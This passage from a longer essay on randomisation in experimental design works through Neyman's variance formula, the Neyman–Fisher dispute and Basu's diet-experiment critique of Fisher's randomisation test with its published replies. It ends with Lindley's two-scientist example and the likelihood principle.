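This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible allocations is τ. Each plot has probability n1/N of receiving the treatment, so every Yi(1) is equally likely to enter the treated mean. Over all allocations, the treated mean therefore averages to the mean of all N values of Yi(1). For the same reason, the untreated mean averages to the mean of all N values of Yi(0). The difference between these two averages is τ.

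The variance of the estimate over the allocations is

S1²/n1 + S0²/n0 − Sτ²/N

Here S1² is the variance of all N yields with the treatment, S0² is the variance of all N yields without it, and Sτ² is the variance of the N individual effects, each with a divisor of N − 1. The first two terms are the usual formula for two independent samples from very large populations. The groups in a trial differ from such samples in two ways. They are drawn from a finite set of plots, which lowers the variance by (S1² + S0²)/N. They also depend on each other, since a plot in one group cannot be in the other, which adds 2S10/N, where S10 is the covariance between the two potential outcomes. Because Sτ² = S1² + S0² − 2S10, the two corrections sum to −Sτ²/N.

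In this example, the same four plots still yield 4, 6, 8 and 10 without fertiliser, but now yield 8, 6, 10 and 8 with it. The effects are 4, 0, 2 and −2, so the average effect is 1.

| Fertilised plots | Fertilised mean | Unfertilised mean | Difference | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 9 | −2 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
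| 2 and 4 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4.67 |

The six differences average 1, as they should. Two of them are off by 3 and the other four are exact, so the variance is (9 + 9)/6 = 3. The formula gives the same result, since S1² is 8/3 and both S0² and Sτ² are 20/3, which makes the variance 4/3 + 10/3 − 5/3 = 3.

The experimenter can estimate S1² from the fertilised plots and S0² from the unfertilised ones, but she cannot estimate Sτ², because she never sees both yields of the same plot. Even the complete lists of yields with fertiliser (6, 8, 8, 10) and without it (4, 6, 8, 10) would not be enough unless she knew which yields belonged to the same plot. If the plots had the same rank in both lists, the effects would be 2, 2, 0 and 0, and the variance would be 4.33 instead of 3. So she leaves out the last term, which makes her estimate conservative.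 Its average, 4.67, is higher than the real variance by Sτ²/N, which is zero if the effect is the same on every plot.

According to Lin and colleagues, Neyman was gloomy about this result and called the usual estimate inaccurate, but later textbook writers welcomed the result. In a large trial, the experimenter can use it to give an interval that includes the average effect in at least about 95 per cent of draws, without assuming that all plots respond alike.

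### The quarrel of 1935

Neyman and Fisher disagreed publicly about the average effect in 1935, when Neyman read a paper on randomised blocks and Latin squares to the Royal Statistical Society. Neyman's null hypothesis was that the treatments have the same average yield over the field, and he argued that Fisher's test for Latin squares could be biased under it. In the discussion, Neyman said that as long as the averages were equal, effects on single plots were of academic interest only. Fisher answered that his test was designed for exactly the hypothesis that the treatments make no difference at all. If the fertiliser had lowered the yield of plot 4 by 6 instead of 2, the effects would have been 4, 0, 2 and −6, which average zero, so Neyman's hypothesis would be true and Fisher's false.

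Each hypothesis suits a different question. A farmer who must sow one variety over a whole field cares about the average effect. An average of zero that conceals gains and losses would mislead a scientist who wants to know whether a substance affects plants at all. Senn (2004) argues that people confuse the different purposes of a trial because one analysis can serve them all when the effect is the same for every unit, a condition that does not generally hold.

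The choice affects the test's error rate. Ding and Dasgupta (2016), in *A randomization-based perspective of analysis of variance*, simulated trials of three treatments with equal averages but different effects on different units. They applied Fisher's randomisation test with the usual F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. At a nominal level of 5 per cent, the test rejected in 1.0 to 2.3 per cent of draws when the groups were of equal size, and in 12.6 to 18.9 per cent when the smallest group had the most variable outcomes. They propose a statistic that weights each group by its size divided by its variance. With this statistic, the test remains exact for Fisher's hypothesis, and in large trials its error probability under Neyman's does not exceed the nominal level.

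### One field in one season

Neyman's guarantee, like Fisher's, holds on average over draws. If chance assigns the fertiliser to plots 3 and 4, the experimenter finds a difference of 4 with an estimated variance of 2, although the true effect is 1. In both of the allocations with the largest errors, she underestimates the real variance of 3, because the gradient makes the two ends of the field differ while neighbouring plots stay similar. As with the sunnier spots in Darwin's pots, she can see the imbalance after the draw, because both fertilised plots are at the same end.

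Yates, who had worked with Fisher and supported randomising, thought that Fisher chose to ignore this. In 1965 he wrote that an experimenter cares much more about the estimates from the arrangement she has than about a hypothetical population of arrangements. He thought that if the results show a large and obvious gradient, the statistician should correct for it by fitting a line to the plot positions, and should say so openly. He accepted that such corrections generally bias the estimate of error over the full set of allocations.

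Fisher made a similar concession about design. The American statistician Leonard Savage asked him what he would do if he drew a Latin square at random and got a Knut Vik square. Fisher said he thought he would draw again, and that ideally someone should develop a theory that excludes regular squares. Yates proposed excluding the diagonal squares as well, so that the two biases cancel and the estimate remains valid over the remaining squares.

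Randomising the plots also does not extend the result to other seasons. Neyman's average effect in this model is defined for these plots in this year, and Speed notes that yields often vary far more between years and places than one would expect from the error within a trial. He adds that Fisher did not adequately answer two questions: what to do when the draw produces an obviously undesirable layout, and whether to condition the analysis on the layout drawn, which Speed calls "an obvious ancillary".

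## Basu's diet experiment: the objection that the allocation is ancillary

Speed's description of the layout as an obvious ancillary repeated a point Basu had made ten years earlier in *Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data* (1980). Basu concluded there that Fisher's randomisation test is "not logically viable", arguing much of his case through an invented conversation between a scientist, a statistician and himself. The journal printed comments by Hinkley, Kempthorne, Rubin, David Lane and Dennis Lindley, followed by Basu's reply. Lindley, a leading Bayesian, applauded the paper, while the other four each defended something it had criticised.

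The scientist wants to know whether an improved diet makes animals gain more weight than the standard one. He sorts 30 animals into 15 pairs, matched for sex, litter and so on. In each pair he tosses a fair coin to decide which animal gets the improved diet. Some weeks later, the treated animal has gained more than its partner in all 15 pairs, and the total of the differences is large.

The statistician treats these results as Fisher treated Darwin's plants. He holds everything fixed, including which animals caught infections, except the coin tosses. Of the 2^15 = 32,768 patterns of signs, only the one with all plus signs gives a total as large as the observed one. The significance level is therefore 1/2^15, or about 0.00003.

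The scientist is puzzled that the size of the total doesn't affect the significance level. Any 15 positive differences would have given the same level, whether the treated animals gained an extra gram or an extra kilogram. Kempthorne replied by asking what the total is supposed to be large compared with. Nobody can call it large without some outside knowledge of how much such animals vary.

But the scientist has outside knowledge. He has analysed the diets and found that the improved one contains more protein and vitamins. He knows how the same animals did on the standard diet in earlier experiments, and that six animals caught a virus, five of them on the improved diet. He is amazed that the statistician can do without all this. Kempthorne answered that a decent statistician would try to take such facts into account, and that nobody regards the randomisation test as the whole of an analysis.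 Rubin would keep the test for the rare occasions when someone wants only to check a sharp hypothesis with a statistic chosen in advance. Even the test's defenders did not think that its significance level sums up all the evidence, but they disagreed with Basu about whether it measures any.

### The median instead of the total

Basu, speaking as the author, asks what would happen if the statistician used the median of the 15 differences instead of their total. The median is the eighth largest difference. Another pattern of signs gives a median at least as high only if the eight largest differences all stay positive, while the other seven can have any sign. The level is therefore 1/2^8, or about 0.004, which is 128 times the level for the total.

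Elsewhere in the paper, Basu compares two sets of seven numbers. One set is −5, −4, −1, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and the other runs from 62 to 68. If the median is the statistic, both sets have a level of 1/16, although the second looks like much stronger evidence of a positive effect. If the total is the statistic, the levels are 17/128 and 1/128. Hinkley and Rubin objected that this part of the paper concerns a different test, which assumes a symmetric distribution and involves no physical draw. The arithmetic is the same for both tests, and Basu replied that the logic is essentially the same too.

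Hinkley saw a fallacy in the complaint about the median. He wrote that a significance level belongs to a particular statistic, not to the data, and that the scientist has to specify which measure matters. Basu found it curious that a statistician should think the choice of statistic is not a statistical problem. Welsh (2011), in *Basu on Randomization Tests*, points out that statisticians had long known about this difficulty. It led Neyman and Pearson to compare tests by their power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given kind. Kempthorne chose the total on similar grounds, because he had in mind a treatment that adds the same amount to every unit.

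Power is a good reason to choose one statistic before the experiment. But a reader can't use it to determine whether the finished experiment provides evidence of strength 0.00003 or 0.004, and there may be no answer if a significance level always depends on the statistic as well as the data.

Welsh raises a related problem for Hinkley's view that randomising makes the usual normal-theory analysis valid. In a dialogue in Basu's manner, a statistician finds no effect. The scientist then remembers that one reading was extremely large and may have come from some other process, and that he supplied the logarithms of his measurements. With the odd reading removed, the effect is significant. If the random draw justifies the normal-theory analysis whatever the data look like, it justifies the analysis with or without the odd reading, and on either scale. The scientist asks what he should do. A frequentist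 would tell him to fix the analysis in advance, which protects the error probability but doesn't help with a fault he notices only afterwards.

### A biased coin

The scientist next asks why the coin had to be fair. Suppose he listed the two animals in each pair as first and second, tossed a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time, and gave the improved diet to the first animal if the coin landed heads. Let m be the number of pairs in which the first animal got the improved diet. Basu calculates that the level for the same perfect record is now (1/4)^m (3/4)^(15−m).

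| Pairs in which the first-listed animal got the improved diet (m) | Significance level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.00016 |
| 8 | 0.000002 |
| 15 | 0.000000001 |

Each additional head divides the level by three. The scientist calls this "patently absurd", because m reflects only the order in which he happened to write down the animals.

The formula gives a level that is correct as an error probability. If the diet makes no difference, one animal in each pair would gain more than the other whichever one was treated. The treated animals then gain more in all 15 pairs only if the coin picks the faster-growing animal every time. The probability of picking it is 1/4 in pairs where it is listed first and 3/4 where it is listed second. The level is therefore the probability that a useless diet would appear better in all 15 pairs, given these animals and this list. *Randomization-based Inference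 for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* proves that the test keeps its guarantee when units have unequal probabilities of treatment, as long as the experimenter knows those probabilities.

Casella and Gopal (2011), in *Basu's Work on Randomization and Data Analysis*, think the coin's bias is itself the problem. They imagine that the animals live in 15 rows of two cages, and that those on the left grow faster because they get more sun. If the coin usually puts the animal on the left on the standard diet, that diet will look better than it is. They take Fisher to require that all allocations have the same probability, but note that he never gave a mathematical argument for this. The test does not need equal probabilities. Zhang and Zhao require only that the analyst knows the distribution from which the experimenter drew the allocation. In the sunny-cage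 example, the analyst allows for the sun by using the coin's real bias. If the improved diet had no effect, the animals on it would then grow faster in all 15 rows with probability (1/4)^15.

Kempthorne gave a better reason for using a fair coin, which is that equal probabilities give the experimenter a chance of detecting an effect. He judged a way of experimenting by its operating characteristics, meaning how it performs over repeated use, and thought that a scientist who does not care about them is a poor one. If one allocation has a probability of 0.99, the significance level will be at least 0.99 whenever the experimenter draws that allocation, even if the treatment has an enormous effect. With M equally probable allocations, the level can be as low as 1/M.

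This explains why one should design an experiment with a fair coin, but the scientist has already used a biased one, and he is sure that the order of his list has nothing to do with growth. Hinkley agreed. He thought the level that depends on m is suitably cautious for an experimenter who knowingly exploits the bias. But this scientist apparently did not cheat, so he held that the level is still 1/2^15 because, as Fisher had put it, "Nature has done the randomization for us". Hinkley thought Basu's statistician had mistaken a sufficient condition for a necessary one.

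A short calculation supports him. Suppose the faster-growing animal is equally likely to be listed first or second. The coin then picks that animal with probability 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2. If this holds independently for every pair, the probability of a perfect record is 1/2^15, as with a fair coin.

Rubin turned this into a rule. The analyst has to take the order of the list into account if it might be related to growth, but should leave it out if everyone accepts that it is not. She leaves out the random numbers that produced the allocation in the same way, because holding them fixed would make only one allocation possible and leave her with no test.

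Hinkley and Rubin together remove the absurdity, but their solution makes the level depend on an opinion about the animals, namely whether the order of a list is relevant to their growth. Basu's statistician had boasted that the argument needs no assumptions beyond a coin whose probabilities are fully known. If m is 0, a reader who thinks the order may be relevant should report 0.013, and a reader who is sure it is not should report 0.00003.

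### A single toss

The scientist then admits that he did not toss a coin for each pair. He could see differences in weight, height and blood characteristics even within the pairs, so he worked hard to form two groups that matched closely on average, with one animal from each pair in each group. He then chose which group would get the improved diet by what amounted to one toss of a fair coin.

The statistician replies that he would not have touched these data "with a long pole". There are only two possible allocations, so the reference set contains only the observed total and its negative. The significance level is 1/2 if the total is positive and 1 otherwise. The scientist, "utterly flabbergasted", protests that balancing the groups made it harder for a large difference to arise by accident.

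The dispute arises because the calculation treats the 15 consistent differences as fixed. If the diet makes no difference, one group was going to outgain the other in all 15 pairs, whichever got the improved diet, and the toss only decided whether that group would be the treated one. The statistician accepts the differences as a fact about the animals and finds nothing remarkable in a coin landing one way. The scientist finds it incredible that two groups he had matched so carefully would differ in the same direction 15 times if the diet did nothing. The randomisation test doesn't take this into account, because the toss does not determine how similar the groups are.

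Casella and Gopal quote a similar question that Basu asked about the tea-tasting experiment. If the experimenter had chosen at random from ten haphazard arrangements of the cups instead of all 70, the same perfect score on the same tea would have had a significance level of 1/10 instead of 1/70.

Hinkley replied that he suspected the scientist's estimate was accurate, but thought nobody could attach a reliable standard error to it from the information given. He cited Tedin's squares as evidence that a systematic layout can be precise and still give a misleading estimate of its precision. He considered the levels of 1/2 and 1 "apparently silly" and took them only as a warning of possible difficulty. This is sensible, but it means abandoning the idea that a level of 1/2 shows the evidence is weak.

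Kempthorne conceded nothing. He said he could proceed if the scientist told him which allocations had been possible, but he might well find repeated sampling useless for interpreting the results. He would then have to rely on a prior opinion and decide how far to believe it. He wrote, "Your data are not significant to me", and added that they might be significant to the scientist.

This answer explains well why the experiment might not persuade a stranger, who has only the scientist's word that the groups were alike. If the scientist, without realising it, put the livelier animal from each pair in the same group, a useless diet would have had an even chance of a perfect record. The level of 1/2 is the right error probability for that case, but it does not measure how likely the case is, which depends partly on how carefully the scientist matched the groups.

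A better design could have satisfied both men. There are 16,384 ways to split the 15 pairs into two groups, and the scientist could have drawn at random from the well-balanced ones. According to *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design* (2020), a two-sided test at level α can reject the null hypothesis only if no single allocation has a probability above α/2. At the 5 per cent level, that requires at least 40 allocations, or 20 balanced splits with a coin toss to decide which group gets which diet. If the scientist had drawn from the best-balanced 1 per cent of splits, he would have had about 328 allocations, and his perfect record would have had a one-sided significance level of about 0.003. However, this does not settle what he may conclude from the experiment he has already run.

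### Two balls in an urn

The statistician dismisses the single toss as uninformative because its sample space, the set of possible results, has only two points. Basu had heard the same reason from three eminent colleagues. Basu refutes it with an example involving two urns.

One urn contains two balls, which are either both white or both black. Drawing one ball shows which, although only two results are possible. In a second urn, the proportion of white balls is either 1/4 or 3/4. The experimenter draws balls one at a time, putting each back, until the colours drawn are more than 100 times as probable under one proportion as under the other. She then records only which proportion they favour. Each white ball multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by three and each black ball divides it by three, so she stops when one colour is five ahead, at a ratio of 3^5 = 243. Her record has only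 two possible values, but it is wrong in only one experiment in 244 on average.

The urns show that the number of possible results does not determine how informative an experiment is, but not that the statistician calculated the wrong level. In both urns, the probabilities of the two results depend heavily on the hypothesis, but in the single toss, each allocation has probability 1/2 whether or not the diet works. No test based on the toss alone can therefore give a level below 1/2.

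Basu accepts this and blames the test. He argues that the scientist's real experiment had a huge number of possible results, because the animals could have gained many different amounts of weight. The statistician held the animals, the infections and every other source of error fixed, then complained that only two results were possible. If the scientist's data are informative, the information is in the weights, and the scientist needs some view of how much weights normally vary to use it.

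*Randomization does not help much, comparability does* retells the dialogue and concludes that the two men are talking past each other, since one wants comparable groups and the other wants a known distribution. That is fair, but it doesn't settle which of these a conclusion about the diet requires.

### An ancillary statistic and its purpose

Basu's main objection is that the outcome of the randomisation is an ancillary statistic, and Fisher had advised statisticians to hold those fixed. Before the draw, nobody knows which animals will get the improved diet. The draw removes that uncertainty early in the experiment, and Basu sees no reason to return to it once the weights have been recorded. Randomising, he writes, "cannot generate any information on its own". This objection does not depend on the coin being biased or tossed only once.

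In his answer to the critics, Basu takes the unknown parameters to be the two potential outcomes of each of the 30 animals, 60 numbers in all. The scientist wants to know the average difference between the two diets. The probability of the actual allocation was 1/2^15 with the fair coin, (1/4)^m (3/4)^(15−m) with the biased coin and 1/2 with the single toss. None of these depends on the 60 numbers. A Bayesian scientist who believes that the list order is irrelevant, and who saw the same animals gain the same weights on the same diets, would therefore draw the same conclusion in all three cases. The frequentist's level varies because it is calculated from the allocation, the only part of the data that carries no information about the effect of diet.

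Basu agrees that the analyst needs to know which animals got the improved diet, because she could learn nothing about the diet from the 30 weights alone. But he asks why she also needs to know how probable that allocation was.

Basu's own method also has a drawback. The scientist sees only 30 of the 60 numbers, and what he believes about the other 30 depends on his prior opinion about how closely they are related to the ones he has seen. Basu says that the scientist must have revised his opinion drastically. But a scientist who saw no connection between what an animal gained on one diet and what it, or its partner, would have gained on the other would learn nothing about the missing outcomes.

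Kempthorne answered "Yes and no" to the claim that the draw is ancillary. He granted that the probabilities of the draw do not depend on a model of the weights, but denied that anyone without such a model can call the draw ancillary. This reply fails because the 60 potential outcomes are the only model Basu needs. Kempthorne could not easily reject them, since Zhang and Zhao list his 1952 book among the early works that based randomisation tests on potential outcomes.

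Kempthorne also reminded Basu that his own earlier work had shown how hard it is to define ancillary statistics. Philip Dawid describes an example from that work in a commentary for *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta, 2011). The six faces of a loaded die have probabilities (1−θ)/12, (2−θ)/12, (3−θ)/12, (1+θ)/12, (2+θ)/12 and (3+θ)/12, where θ is unknown. Suppose the die shows 1. Whatever θ is, the probability of getting either 1 or 4 is 1/6, and the probability of getting either 1 or 6 is 1/3. Both facts about the result are therefore ancillary, but the probability of a 1 is (1−θ)/2 given the first and (1−θ)/4 given the second, so a frequentist who wants to condition has to choose between them.

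The die example is a problem for anyone who treats conditioning on an ancillary statistic as a simple rule, but it does little to defend the randomisation test, because it is clear which ancillary statistic Basu means in the diet experiment. The example is not a problem for a Bayesian, because the two probabilities differ only by a factor of two, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

Hinkley had a better reply. He conceded that Basu was technically correct if randomising had validated a parametric model, but said that it is easy to forget the purpose of an ancillary statistic, which is to indicate the "set of comparable cases" for the observed result. By "comparable" he meant roughly that the samples are equally informative. The mathematical definition requires reducing that set to an infinitesimal slice, which he thought often unnecessary and sometimes "plain foolish".

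This explains why a frequentist might condition on the coin that selects 5 trials or 100 but not on the coins that allocate the diets. Three successes in 5 trials and 60 in 100 are not comparable, because the second estimate is far more precise. If nothing distinguishes the two animals in a pair, treating one is as informative as treating the other, so there is no reason to condition on the allocation that occurred. But if most of the heavier animals happened to get the improved diet, the analyst should compare the result only with allocations that were lopsided in the same way.

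Later work shows such partial conditioning is possible. *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies* proves that the test keeps its error guarantee if the analyst restricts the reference set to allocations that meet a criterion specified beforehand. *A conditional randomization test to account for covariate imbalance in randomized experiments* (2015) traces the idea to Fisher, who thought the reference set need not include every result that might have occurred.

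Basu said he could not understand what Hinkley meant. He pointed out that there are only finitely many allocations, so holding one fixed does not produce an infinitesimal slice. He thought the charge applied better to the randomisation test, which fixes everything except the allocation. He added that anyone who pushes Fisher's advice to the limit becomes a Bayesian.

Hinkley's reply meets part of the objection, because none of this answers his question about purpose. A statistic need not be held fixed just because it is ancillary. But someone has to decide which allocations are comparable, and fewer will qualify as the scientist learns more about his animals. This scientist could see differences in every pair. If he counted only allocations that matched the actual one in weight, height and blood characteristics, he might have very few left.

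Rubin also defended the logic of the test using the three options mentioned earlier. A properly conducted draw rules out a mistake about its probabilities, so the scientist who tossed 15 fair coins must believe either that the diet matters or that he has witnessed an event with a probability of 1/32,768.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. It uses the draw without treating the draw alone as evidence about the diet, but the scientist can't tell from it how strongly to prefer one explanation to the other, because he also needs to know how probable the perfect record would be if the diet worked. If the diet gave each treated animal a 90 per cent chance of outgaining its partner, independently of the other pairs, the record would have a probability of about 0.2, almost 7,000 times as high as for a useless diet. If the chance were 60 per cent, the probability would be 0.0005, only about 15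 times as high, and the significance level would still be 0.00003.

### The scientist's surprise

Lane found Basu's argument against Fisher's reasoning convincing, but thought that the figure of 1/2^15 could be justified without that reasoning. His justification starts from the scientist's beliefs, before the experiment, about how much each animal would weigh at the end on the standard diet. Lane calls the scientist's state of knowledge "null neutrality" if it meets two conditions. First, the scientist has the same expectations for both animals in each pair. Second, if the diets were equivalent, learning the results for some pairs would not make him expect either animal to do better in the remaining pairs.

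Suppose that both conditions hold and that the diet makes no difference. The scientist then assigns a probability of 1/2 to the treated animal in the first pair gaining more. Whatever the result, he assigns the same probability for the next pair, and so on through all 15 pairs. His probability that the treated animal gains more in every pair is therefore 1/2^15, which he calculates without relying on the coin.

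The condition about learning from other pairs is demanding. The scientist might have kept all the treated animals in one room and their partners in another. If the treated animals had then gained more in the first ten pairs, he would suspect that their room was better and expect them to gain more in the other five pairs too. The probabilities would no longer be 1/2 each, much as with Fisher's draughty greenhouse.

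Lane tests his interpretation on the case of a scientist who allocates the diets with a computer's random digits, giving the improved diet to the animal listed first if the digit is even. When the scientist is about to write up his perfect record, the computer centre tells him that a faulty program made only about 40 per cent of the digits even. The significance level changes from 1/2^15 to somewhere between 0.000001 and 0.0005 by Fisher's reasoning, depending on the order of the cage addresses, but stays the same by Lane's, because the news about the computer doesn't alter what the scientist expected of his animals.

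If the scientist had known about the fault beforehand, his own probability would again be 1/2^15, but his readers might suspect him of favouring the improved diet, perhaps unintentionally. Lane thinks the real use of a fair draw is to assure the public, and the scientist himself, that he honestly regarded the two animals in each pair as interchangeable.

Basu agreed with most of this. If the scientist could not tell the animals in a pair apart and believed the diets were equivalent, 1/2^15 would measure how surprised he should be, however the diets were allocated. But Basu's scientist can tell the animals apart, since one is heavier and the other is older. Basu imagines the statisticians telling the scientist to "Randomize and close your eyes!" The scientist obeys and is still not greatly surprised by the result, because he already knew that the improved diet was better.

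Lane's approach also supports the scientist's claim that balancing his groups made the result harder to explain away. Suppose that in each pair he thinks one animal is stronger and has a 60 per cent chance of gaining more if the diets are equivalent, independently of the other pairs. If the treated group contains 8 of the 15 stronger animals, his probability that the treated animal gains more in every pair, given equivalent diets, is 0.6^8 × 0.4^7, or about 0.000028. That is slightly below 1/2^15 and far below 1/2. If all 15 stronger animals had been in the treated group, the probability would have been about 0.0005.

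Of all the replies, Lane's gives the significance level the clearest meaning for an experiment that is already over, but it does so by replacing the coin's probabilities with the scientist's beliefs. This keeps the number but gives up the frequentist argument for it. Kempthorne could not have accepted this, because he wanted a result that did not depend on trusting the scientist's opinions.

Kempthorne had also remarked that a poker player who never randomises will lose his money. Basu asked whether he really thought that the scientist was playing poker against Mother Nature. Senn (1994), in *Fisher's game with the devil*, explains the criticism behind this joke: we should use whatever we know about Nature, because it is not a malevolent opponent and knows nothing about us. This is a strong argument when only Nature is involved, but a scientist who publishes his results also has readers,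 who cannot inspect his animals or his motives. A fair draw with many possible allocations gives them an error probability that they can check without sharing his beliefs. Basu was willing to have the draw notarised for their benefit, but he did not accept that its probabilities should then measure what the scientist had found.

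## Lindley's two scientists: conditionality and the likelihood principle

In his comment on Basu's paper, which DasGupta reprints, Lindley added an example he had used in his classes. Two scientists, A and B, each want to know whether a treatment improves the yield of four units. Each will give two units the treatment (T) and keep the other two as controls (C). A picks one of the six possible layouts at random. B thinks TTCC and CCTT are unsatisfactory because they put both treated units at one end, so he picks at random from the other four. By chance, both draw TCTC and get yields of 5, 4, 3 and 2.

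Under the sharp null hypothesis, the four yields would have been the same whatever the layout.

| Layout | Treated total | Control total | Difference | Who might have drawn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTCC | 9 | 5 | 4 | A |
| TCTC (the actual draw) | 8 | 6 | 2 | A and B |
| TCCT | 7 | 7 | 0 | A and B |
| CTTC | 7 | 7 | 0 | A and B |
| CTCT | 6 | 8 | −2 | A and B |
| CCTT | 5 | 9 | −4 | A |

Two of A's six layouts give a difference of 2 or more, so she reports a significance level of 2/6, or 33 per cent. Only one of B's four does, so he reports 25 per cent. They used the same layout and got the same yields, and their levels differ only because A could have drawn TTCC or CCTT, although she didn't. Lindley thought this absurd enough to dismiss the randomisation test. A scientist who chose between TCTC and CTCT with a single toss, as in Basu's dialogue, would report 1/2.

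Lindley expected some readers to answer that such gaps are small in practice, and that the levels usually agree with those from normal theory. In that case, he asked, why not use normal theory? Here the t-test gives both scientists 28 per cent, because it does not depend on which other layouts they might have drawn. But Fisher's followers trusted the t-test because of the random allocation, and in this example only A's draw supports it. If the treatment has no effect, the squared difference between the two means averages 1.67 over A's six layouts, and so does her estimated variance. Over B's four layouts the averages are 0.5 and 2.25, so B would overestimate his error, as the users of Knut Vik squares did.

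Other readers might say that A and B should reach different conclusions because they began with different ideas about the units. Lindley replied that this gives up the claim, often made for significance tests, that they let the data speak for themselves, and that it "plays straight into the Bayesian camp". B's suspicion that the units at one end are better should also affect how he interprets yields that fall steadily from 5 to 2, but the test uses it only to remove two rows from the table. If A came to share the suspicion after her draw, her significance level would still be 33 per cent.

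A better frequentist reply is that A and B followed procedures with different error probabilities. Suppose the treatment does nothing and both scientists would announce an effect for any difference of 2 or more. With these four units, A would be wrong in one draw out of three and B in one out of four. B lowered his risk by excluding a layout that would have misled him, and procedures with different risks can produce the same data.

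This is correct about the procedures, but a reader who takes the levels as measures of evidence must conclude that B's yields are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis than A's identical yields. Basu gives an extreme example of an error probability that does not measure evidence. An unknown quantity θ lies between 0 and 1, and a statistician generates a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with θ. If the number is below 0.05, he announces that θ is below 1/2. If it is above 0.95, he announces that θ is at least 1/2. Otherwise he says only that θ is between 0 and 1. His announcements are true 95 per cent of the time whatever θ is, but when he announces that θ is below 1/2, he has no reason to think so. A frequentist can object that he should have held the random number fixed, since it is ancillary, but A's layout also came from a random number.

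### Why the probability of the layout cancels

A Bayesian would treat the two trials alike. Let a be the allocation, y the yields and θ whatever is unknown about the treatment and the units. The probability of all the data is

p(a, y | θ) = p(a) × p(y | a, θ)

The factor p(a) is 1/6 for A and 1/4 for B. Neither scientist's draw depended on θ, so p(a) does not involve θ and cancels in Bayes' rule. Basu used the same factorisation for sample surveys, where p(a) is the probability of selecting a particular set of people to interview.

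Suppose that A and B both expect untreated units to yield 3 on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. They consider only two possibilities, that the treatment does nothing or that it adds 1 to every yield. The observed yields are then 2.7 times as probable if the treatment adds 1. If A and B each gave the two possibilities equal probability beforehand, both would now give the effect a probability of 73 per cent. If B expects higher yields at one end, he should use a different model and may reach a different conclusion, but the difference would come from his beliefs about the units, not from the layouts he excluded.

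The probability of the layout cancels only if the choice of layout didn't depend on the unknowns. If a scientist had picked TCTC because he could see that units 1 and 3 were the most vigorous, his choice would be informative about the units, and a Bayesian would have to allow for it. In Lindley's example both scientists draw at random, which rules this out, and Lindley favoured a similar precaution when designing experiments.

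### Deriving the likelihood principle

Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, reaches the same conclusion without Bayes' rule, using a proof he credits to Basu and to earlier work by the American statistician Allan Birnbaum. The proof leads to the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data about θ lies in the likelihood, the probability of the observed data as a function of θ. Multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change the evidence.

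The proof has two premises. Under the conditionality principle, if a chance device selects one of two experiments with probabilities that do not depend on θ, the result carries the same information about θ as if the experimenter had planned to run the selected experiment from the start. The similarity principle applies to two experiments whose results can be paired one to one so that paired results have the same probability for every θ. Paired results then carry the same information about θ, because the experiments differ only in how we label their results.

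1. Take a result x1 from experiment E1 and a result x2 from experiment E2 with proportional likelihoods, so that p(x1 | θ) = c × p(x2 | θ) for every θ.
2. Imagine a device that selects E1 with probability 1/(1 + c) and E2 with probability c/(1 + c).
3. In this combined experiment, the result "E1 and x1" has probability p(x1 | θ)/(1 + c), and "E2 and x2" has probability c × p(x2 | θ)/(1 + c). These are equal for every θ.
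4. Swap the labels of these two results and leave all the others alone. No probability changes, so by the similarity principle the two results carry the same information.
5. By the conditionality principle, "E1 and x1" carries the same information as x1 from E1 alone, and "E2 and x2" the same as x2 from E2 alone.
6. Therefore x1 from E1 and x2 from E2 carry the same information.

For the two scientists, c is 1/6 divided by 1/4, or 2/3. The device selects A's procedure with probability 3/5 and B's with probability 2/5. The probability that it selects A's procedure and the layout is TCTC is 3/5 × 1/6 = 1/10, and the corresponding probability for B's is 2/5 × 1/4 = 1/10. Given the layout, the yields have the same probability under either procedure, so steps 4 to 6 apply, and A and B have the same information.

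This example needs only the conditionality principle. A's draw selected one of six experiments, each with a fixed layout, and B's draw selected one of four. If the draw is irrelevant once we know its result, both scientists ran the same experiment, TCTC. An objection to the longer proof may therefore not be enough to defend the randomisation test.

Lindley thought the similarity principle too obvious to need defending, and he found the conditionality principle entirely acceptable on reflection. He noticed that other statisticians accept the conditionality principle when they ignore the sample sizes they might have used, but resist it when it would undermine their significance tests.

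Lindley considered in detail the objection that some tests check only whether a single null hypothesis fits the data, without naming an alternative. Fisher's test can take this form, since its calculation requires only the sharp null hypothesis. Such tests have no θ to vary, so there are no likelihoods to compare. Lindley conceded that the conditionality principle is doubtful here too, because a question about the null hypothesis of one experiment may not be the same question in the other. But he answered that such a test makes no sense. Rare events sometimes happen, he argued, so we should keep the null hypothesis unless we can think of an alternative that makes the data appreciably more probable.

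### A flat likelihood

In a randomised trial, such an alternative is hard to find. Suppose, as Basu did for the diet experiment, that θ is the complete table of potential outcomes, here eight yields. Once the scientist has drawn TCTC, the table determines the yields she will see. So p(y | a, θ) is 1 if the table agrees with the four observed yields and 0 if it doesn't, and the likelihood is either p(a) or 0.

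| Yields without treatment | Yields with treatment | Average effect | Likelihood for A | Likelihood for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 3, 3 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 6, 4, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 3, 1 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 0, 4, 0, 2 | 5, 90, 3, 90 | 45.5 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The data rule out the last table, because unit 1 yielded 5 with the treatment, not 6. All the tables that agree with the data have the same likelihood, whether the treatment has no effect on the yield, reduces it or multiplies it. The likelihood alone therefore gives no information about the four missing outcomes or the average effect.

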